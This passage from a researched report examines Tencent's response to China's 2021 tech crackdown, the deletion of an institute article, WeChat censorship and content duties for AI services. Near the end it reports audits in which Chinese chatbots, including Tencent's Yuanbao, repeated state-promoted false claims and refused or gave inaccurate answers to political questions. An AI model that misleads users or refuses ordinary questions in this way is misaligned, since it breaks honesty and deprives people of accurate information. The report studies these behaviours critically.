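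Three days later prosecutors in Beijing's Haidian district began a public-interest lawsuit, alleging that WeChat's youth mode broke the law on protecting minors. Tencent had presented the mode as an example of responsible design. The mode restricted games, videos and search, switched off features for meeting strangers, and let parents choose what a child could open. At the end of August the state restricted minors to playing online games only from 8 to 9 p.m. on Fridays, weekends and public holidays.

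Tencent later reported that minors' playing time in China had fallen by 88% in the last quarter of 2021, and its president, Martin Lau, offered this as an example of technology doing good. The new limit probably caused most of the drop, though Tencent was already using face recognition in 2020 to catch children playing on their grandparents' accounts.

In September the industry ministry told internet companies to stop blocking one another's links. Tencent gradually opened WeChat to Taobao and Tmall but not to Douyin.

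The table compares the main antitrust penalty for Tencent with those for two other platforms.

| Company | What the regulator found | Fine | Other orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, April 2021 | Abuse of dominance by stopping merchants from selling on rival sites | 18.228 billion yuan, 4% of 2019 sales in China | End the practice |
| Tencent, July 2021 | Unreported purchase of a music company, which reduced competition | 500,000 yuan, the legal maximum | End exclusive music licences |
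| Meituan, October 2021 | Abuse of dominance by stopping restaurants from using rival delivery apps | 3.442 billion yuan, 3% of 2020 sales | End the practice and return about 1.29 billion yuan in deposits |

Tencent's fine was small because it was for an unreported merger rather than for abusing dominance. The maximum fine for an unreported merger was 500,000 yuan until legislators raised it in 2022, while the regulator could fine a company a percentage of its sales for abusing dominance. It is harder to explain why the regulator did not open an abuse case over WeChat's link blocking, of which Liu found no public sign by mid-2023. A lack of staff may be part of the reason, since the national antitrust bureau had fewer than 50 posts in 2021. It may also have helped that Tencent was, in Zhu Feida's view, quieter and more compliant than Alibaba.

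Tencent's largest penalty came after the crackdown and was for breaking payment rules, not competition rules. In July 2023 the central bank took nearly 3 billion yuan in fines and confiscated income from Tenpay, Tencent's payments company. Alipay's owner, Ant Group, received a penalty of about 7 billion yuan at the same time.

### A hundred billion yuan for social projects

On 13 April 2021, three days after Alibaba's fine, regulators called in 34 platform companies, including Tencent, and told them to correct their conduct. On 19 April Tencent launched its Sustainable Social Value (SSV) strategy and a division to run it, with an initial 50 billion yuan for areas such as basic science, education, rural development and carbon neutrality. On 17 August China's leaders discussed "common prosperity", the policy of narrowing the gap between rich and poor. The next day Tencent pledged another 50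 billion yuan under that name, bringing its two pledges to more than five times Alibaba's fine.

Ma did not publicly connect any of this with the crackdown. On 8 July, two days before the regulator blocked the Huya–Douyu merger, he spoke by audio link to an AI conference in Shanghai. According to Feng, Ma described Tencent's work with astronomers to search for new stars, repeated the slogan "tech for good" and avoided mentioning the crackdown.

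Li and Zhang's *Technology for Good?* (2025) is the most detailed academic criticism of SSV. It uses documents and interviews with experts to study how Tencent reorganised its social responsibility work as regulation tightened. Li and Zhang call Tencent an "institutional chameleon", meaning a company that changes its structure and language to suit its political surroundings. They accept that the work has brought some social benefits, but find that SSV is increasingly a new area of business, in which Tencent uses its infrastructure to profit from the communities it claims to support. Their criticism is of the company, and it bears on the institute mainly because the institute's slogan became the stated purpose of SSV.

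Two projects from Tencent's account of 2021 show how both findings can be true. During the floods in Henan province that summer, people used a shared Tencent document to match stranded residents with rescuers, which is hard to object to. The document had more than 2.5 million views in 24 hours. In the other project, Tencent worked with a village official in Hunan to turn a local scheme for rewarding good conduct into a WeChat mini program. Villagers earn points that determine their share of the village's collective income. This may well improve village government, and the agriculture ministry was promoting the model, but it also moves part of village government onto WeChat.

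### Conviction, pressure or business

The main argument for Tencent's sincerity is that its charitable work and the Tech for Good slogan came before the crackdown, so the slogan cannot have begun as a response to it. Tencent was already donating computers to a rural school in 2002, and it set up a charitable foundation in 2007. It made Tech for Good part of its mission a year before the crackdown, and by then, Ding reported, it was already relying more on its technology in its social responsibility work.

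The freeze on game approvals came too late to inspire the slogan, though it may have encouraged Ma to adopt it. The slogan could still have been a response to earlier pressure, since officials had worried about game addiction for years and Tencent had introduced parental controls for its games in 2017.

State pressure is by far the best explanation for the timing and size of SSV. Tencent says it launched SSV to make the energy of its pandemic relief work permanent. That could explain why it created a division for social projects, but not why it announced a second 50 billion yuan the day after a leadership meeting and named it after the policy discussed there. Ma was fairly open about the state's role, writing that work of this kind has to start from the country's needs and the government's guidance.

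Business strategy explains more about the form that SSV took. Ma wrote that spending on social value looks like a cost but strengthens the company's base, and he wanted projects that could sustain themselves. Chen (2025), the head of SSV, makes a similar case in *When Tech Meets Social Innovation*, recommending social innovation to companies that want "to unlock growth". Both executives state the commercial motive openly, so critics who point to it are not exposing a secret. The motive doesn't make the projects worthless, but it gives Tencent a reason to prefer social problems that its own products can solve.

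These motives can coexist, and nobody outside Tencent can say how much each contributed. Tencent's treatment of rivals is a better test of whether it believed in Tech for Good, because opening WeChat would have required a sacrifice but no new division. Tencent kept blocking Taobao's links for more than three years after the institute launched Tech for Good, and stopped only when a ministry told it to. Yet in the 2021 report Ma wrote that Tencent had never designed WeChat to centralise or control, or to gather users on its own platform.

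## Research under censorship and content controls

The crackdown also affected what the institute could publish. On the evening of Friday 6 August 2021, Yan Deli, a senior researcher at the institute, warned in an article that China's digital economy was falling further behind America's. The article appeared on Tencent's website and the institute's WeChat account, but by Saturday morning it had disappeared from both.

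According to Feng, Yan wrote that China's big internet companies had grown quickly from 2016 to 2018 and then slowed. Yan compared the world's seven most valuable internet companies, with Tencent sixth and Alibaba seventh. Their combined share of the group's total value was 17.4% at the end of 2015, 23.8% at the end of 2017 and 13.3% by the middle of 2021. The crackdown caused part of the drop by triggering a sell-off in Chinese technology shares. Yan does not seem to have criticised the crackdown directly, but readers could easily take the figures as an estimate of its cost, and they shared the article widely.

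The following Tuesday a prominent scholar of internet policy, Fang Xingdong, replied in the *Global Times*, a Communist Party tabloid. According to the South China Morning Post's *Beijing's Big Tech crackdown stirs a debate*, which spells the name "Xindong", Fang agreed that the gap had widened but blamed the companies' reliance on monopoly, weak innovation and limited expansion abroad. Fang wanted stronger antitrust enforcement to restore competition. Fang could still be right about monopoly, but dated the fall in valuations from 2015, which doesn't fit Yan's figures, since Tencent and Alibaba gained on their American rivals for two more years.

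Fang discussed the gap in a party newspaper four days later, which suggests that the subject itself was not forbidden. The problem was more likely Yan's message that China needed its technology companies, or that the message came from Tencent on the night news broke of a lawsuit over WeChat's youth mode.

It is not known who deleted the article or whether an official ordered it. Tencent did not immediately answer Feng's request for comment. A regulator may have called Tencent, a manager may have become nervous, or the institute may have withdrawn the piece itself. An automatic WeChat filter is less likely, because someone also removed the article from the company's website. The *South China Morning Post* described the removal as censorship by Tencent. That description should be treated with some care because the newspaper belonged to Alibaba, a rival of Tencent and another target of the crackdown,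 though anyone could check that the article was gone.

Political pressure, whether direct or anticipated, is the most likely reason for the deletion of Yan's article. Critics of corporate think tanks usually worry that a company will bury research that hurts its business, but this article, if anything, helped Tencent's business. Because the article was about industrial policy, its deletion doesn't show what the limits are for research on AI ethics.

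### How content control works

The Chinese state holds platforms responsible for what their users publish. In *再思中國民營互聯網企業內容監管合規問題* (2023), Ma Aifang, a media researcher at Peking University, contrasts this with the immunity that Western platforms enjoy. Regulations from 2000 listed nine kinds of banned content, and regulators added two more in 2005. Several are vague, such as content that endangers national security. Ma Aifang thinks some regulators keep the rules vague on purpose, because people who knew exactly where the limit was could safely write up to it. A company that misjudges the limit risks a penalty. In 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China fined Tencent over illegal and pornographic content on QQ, according to Global Voices' *Global digital rights report reveals unexpected boost in transparency* (2025).

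Officials sometimes order removals. On the CAC's instructions, WeChat and other platforms removed some financial commentators' accounts for having distorted economic policy and "badmouthed financial markets", among other offences. Ranking Digital Rights reports the case in *Tencent Holdings Limited* (2022), one of its scorecards rating technology companies on their published policies. Companies don't always obey at once. Ma Aifang cites leaked records showing that staff at the social network Weibo once delayed deleting posts about a murder case until they saw that Tencent's competing service had done so.

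A company can also remove material before anyone asks, which is safer than waiting for a penalty. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, has studied WeChat's filtering in the most detail, though it generally can't tell which blocks officials ordered. *Politics, Rumors, and Ambiguity* (Ng, 2015) tracked more than 36,000 posts on public accounts, the kind the institute uses, and found that sensitive keywords were more common in the posts that WeChat deleted. Citizen Lab's *One App, Two Systems* (2016) found that WeChat filtered private chats for accounts registered to mainland Chinese phone numbers, blocked more words in group chats, and no longer told users when it blocked a message.

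In April 2017 the group published tests of keywords about China's arrests of human rights lawyers. It found 41 keyword combinations that blocked a message, Cendrowski (2017) reported in *China's WeChat Is a Censorship Juggernaut*. Only the sender could still see a blocked message. The tests are about a decade old, and the keyword lists were already changing then.

Finally, authors censor themselves. This is harder to document than laws, fines or deletions, because a paragraph that a researcher decides not to write leaves no public trace. Yan's article is unusual evidence because it was published. Even a complete count of deleted articles would probably understate how much the controls affect the institute.

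Other companies' economists have had similar trouble. In March 2022 WeChat deleted a post in which Shen Jianguang, chief economist of the retailer JD.com, pointed out contradictions in China's surprisingly strong economic data. According to The Star's *Reports questioning strong China growth deleted from WeChat*, the notice that replaced the post mentioned a violation of regulations and "relevant complaints". The notice did not identify the regulation or who had complained.

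Xu (2025), in *Chinese Communication and Media Censorship and Its Digital Governance*, describes Tencent as both a profit-driven platform and an enforcer of state censorship. Even GreatFire, a group that campaigns against Chinese censorship, accepts that Tencent is "not immune" to it. In Yan's case, Tencent both employed the author and owned the platform that removed the article.

GreatFire runs FreeWeChat, an archive that saves WeChat posts containing sensitive keywords and checks whether they later disappear. It labels each missing post as censored or as deleted by its user, and it has preserved more than 700,000 censored posts, according to Index on Censorship's *China media giant Tencent gags anti-censorship website FreeWeChat* (2025). Such a label would have helped in Yan's case, although an archive that looks for words like "Tiananmen" could easily miss an article about market values.

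In June 2025 a security firm acting for Tencent asked the archive's American web host, Vultr, to suspend the site. The firm alleged trademark infringement but also complained that the site displayed articles that WeChat had blocked. Vultr said in November that it would end its service, and GreatFire moved the archive to another host. Tencent may have a valid trademark complaint, since the site uses WeChat's name, but if it gets the site taken down, outsiders will lose one of their few records of what WeChat deletes.

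### Content duties on AI services

Tencent has similar duties for its AI products. Chinese rules require AI providers to detect and restrict content that subverts state power, harms the national image or disrupts social order. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025) describes a new national standard that sets numerical requirements for these duties. A developer must exclude any source of training data in which more than 5% of the material is "illegal or undesirable". Staff must check at least 4,000 items from each body of training data by hand, and at least 96% must pass. The developer must also test the model with a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk.

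Ryan and colleagues wrote for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, which the Australian government set up, and the Human Rights Foundation funded the work. They also found that Tencent sells AI censorship tools to smaller companies, so it earns money from the controls as well as bearing their cost. They argue that "AI safety" in Chinese regulation includes the political stability of the state. When Tencent Research Institute writes about the security of large models, as it did in 2024, it uses a term that officials understand partly in this way.

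There is less evidence about how Tencent's own models behave. Lin and Sadeghi (2025), in *Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate in NewsGuard Audit*, tested Tencent's chatbot Yuanbao and four other Chinese chatbots on false claims that Beijing promotes. The chatbots failed to give accurate information 60% of the time. That figure covers all five, so Yuanbao may have done better or worse, and Tencent has probably changed Yuanbao a good deal since July 2025. Some answers counted as failures, such as "Taiwan is a part of China", stated Beijing's official position, which a Chinese company could hardly let its chatbot contradict.

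Pan and Xu's *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* compares Chinese and foreign models on 145 political questions. The Chinese models refused more often and gave shorter and less accurate answers. The difference shrank on less sensitive questions, which suggests that weaker technology doesn't fully explain it. But the study is observational, and Pan and Xu caution that it doesn't establish regulation as the cause.

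### Which ethical questions the institute can ask

The controls leave much of AI ethics open to researchers. The state has itself acted against online fraud, harm to children, companies' misuse of personal data and the treatment of delivery workers by algorithms, so a researcher can criticise companies on these subjects and still agree with the government. Writing about state surveillance or political censorship is much harder, because it would mean criticising the government.

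Companies' conduct has followed the same pattern. MacKinnon (2021), in *Chinese tech giants among most improved companies in digital rights index*, wrote that Chinese companies had become better at protecting users from threats unrelated to government surveillance and a bit more open about moderating content for reasons other than state censorship.

Judging by their subjects, nine of the institute's works from 2020 to 2026 fit this pattern: its papers on AI hiring, data competition and the internet clause, the ARCC slides, the AI white paper, the reports on deep synthesis, explainable AI and large models, and the research on chatbots for vulnerable users. None is mainly about state surveillance or political censorship. The deep synthesis report covered election interference, but that is a fairly safe topic in a country without competitive national elections.

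This is a small sample of the institute's better-known work, and a passage in one of the longer reports could still touch on either subject. The gap also doesn't prove that anyone has banned them. Tencent pays the institute to study what affects Tencent, and a company's researchers would probably concentrate on its business in any country. Comparing how the institute treats the same practice in China and abroad would be a better test. If it wrote at length about American police using facial recognition but ignored Chinese police doing so, lack of interest in the subject would not explain the omission.

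The gap matters for the charge of ethics-washing because it includes one of the clearest conflicts between Tencent's principles and its conduct. A filter that hides a message without telling the sender offers none of the rights in ARCC's "comprehensible" principle, such as the chance to challenge a decision. The filters Citizen Lab tested mostly matched keywords, which hardly counts as AI, but Ryan and colleagues report that AI now does much of the online censorship in China. The institute's researchers may well see the conflict and be unable to publish on it.

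They also have to guess what is allowed, because the limits change. The institute posted its papers on platform competition in April 2020, apparently without trouble, but Yan's article was removed in August 2021. In April 2023, as Ma Aifang notes, the CAC began a three-month campaign against false information about private companies and entrepreneurs. By then, Yan's defence of the technology industry would probably have caused less trouble. An author who can't predict the next campaign has good reason to be more cautious than the current rules require.

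Chinese debate about AI policy is real despite these controls. Sheehan traced a term in the deep synthesis rules to the institute, and Fang and Yan disagreed about something important, although only Fang's side stayed online. Companies also keep some choice over what they publish. Ma Aifang examined 1,698 news items that Tencent sent out on WeChat in the first half of 2020, of which 645 concerned the coronavirus. Sixty-one of these were negative, and nearly half of those were about China, including reports of local officials losing their posts. None criticised the central government. Regulators were encouraging praise of officials, but Tencent ran only 26 items praising party members and officials, compared with 66 about ordinary citizens helping others.

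Ma Aifang attributes these choices to a desire for more readers rather than for freer speech. This makes the comparison with the institute less encouraging, because a news service gains traffic by publishing close to the limit of what censors allow, while a policy research unit that wants officials to read its reports gains very little from doing so.

### What Tencent could disclose anyway

Tencent often has a legal reason not to disclose its practices, but not always. Since its early scorecards, Ranking Digital Rights has tried to distinguish disclosures that the law forbids from those Tencent could make. Its 2019 assessment accepted that Chinese law forbids disclosures about government demands, but found no legal barrier to better policies on handling and securing users' information. Tencent could also have explained how it responds to private requests to remove content. Similarly, the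 2018 scorecard noted that Chinese law required companies to keep network logs for at least six months but did not stop them from telling users about it.

Tencent made some progress in the latest index, from April 2025. According to Altiorem's *Ranking digital rights*, it scored 30% and ranked eleventh of 14 companies, whereas in 2022 it scored 25% and shared last place. No company scored above 50%. Tencent's governance score rose by nearly 15 points, and it made its first commitment on human rights. It also promised to "carefully review" government demands for user information and to notify users where the law permits, Global Voices reported.

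Tencent still disclosed nothing about government demands to remove content or hand over data, according to Ranking Digital Rights' *2025 RDR Index spotlights stagnation from Big Tech despite seismic shifts* (2025). Chinese law probably explains this, but it less easily explains why Tencent's monthly reports on its "crackdowns" on illegal information omit the volume of content affected, or why its account of how it handles private removal requests had become outdated or incomplete. Tencent had disclosed more about private requests in 2022, according to Ranking Digital Rights' *Executive Summary* (2025), so it had evidently been able to do so.

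*Why Chinese tech giants are racing to improve transparency* (Jie Zhang, 2025) attributes the companies' improvement to pressure from investors and regulators. In 2022 the rating agency Sustainalytics downgraded Tencent, citing its role in censorship, and investors then sold more than $1 billion of its shares. Pressure from campaigners has had less visible effect. The digital rights group Access Now asked Tencent to assess the risks of its content enforcement, advertising and algorithms, and had received no reply by 20 October 2025. Most of the American companies it wrote to had not replied either.

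Ranking Digital Rights does not assess the institute, but its distinction also applies to the institute. If an official ordered the removal of Yan's article, Tencent may not have been free to say so. It could presumably still publish the institute's ordinary rules for approving and withdrawing research, including whether the public relations or legal departments see a report before release. It could also leave a notice in place of a withdrawn article, as WeChat did for Shen's.
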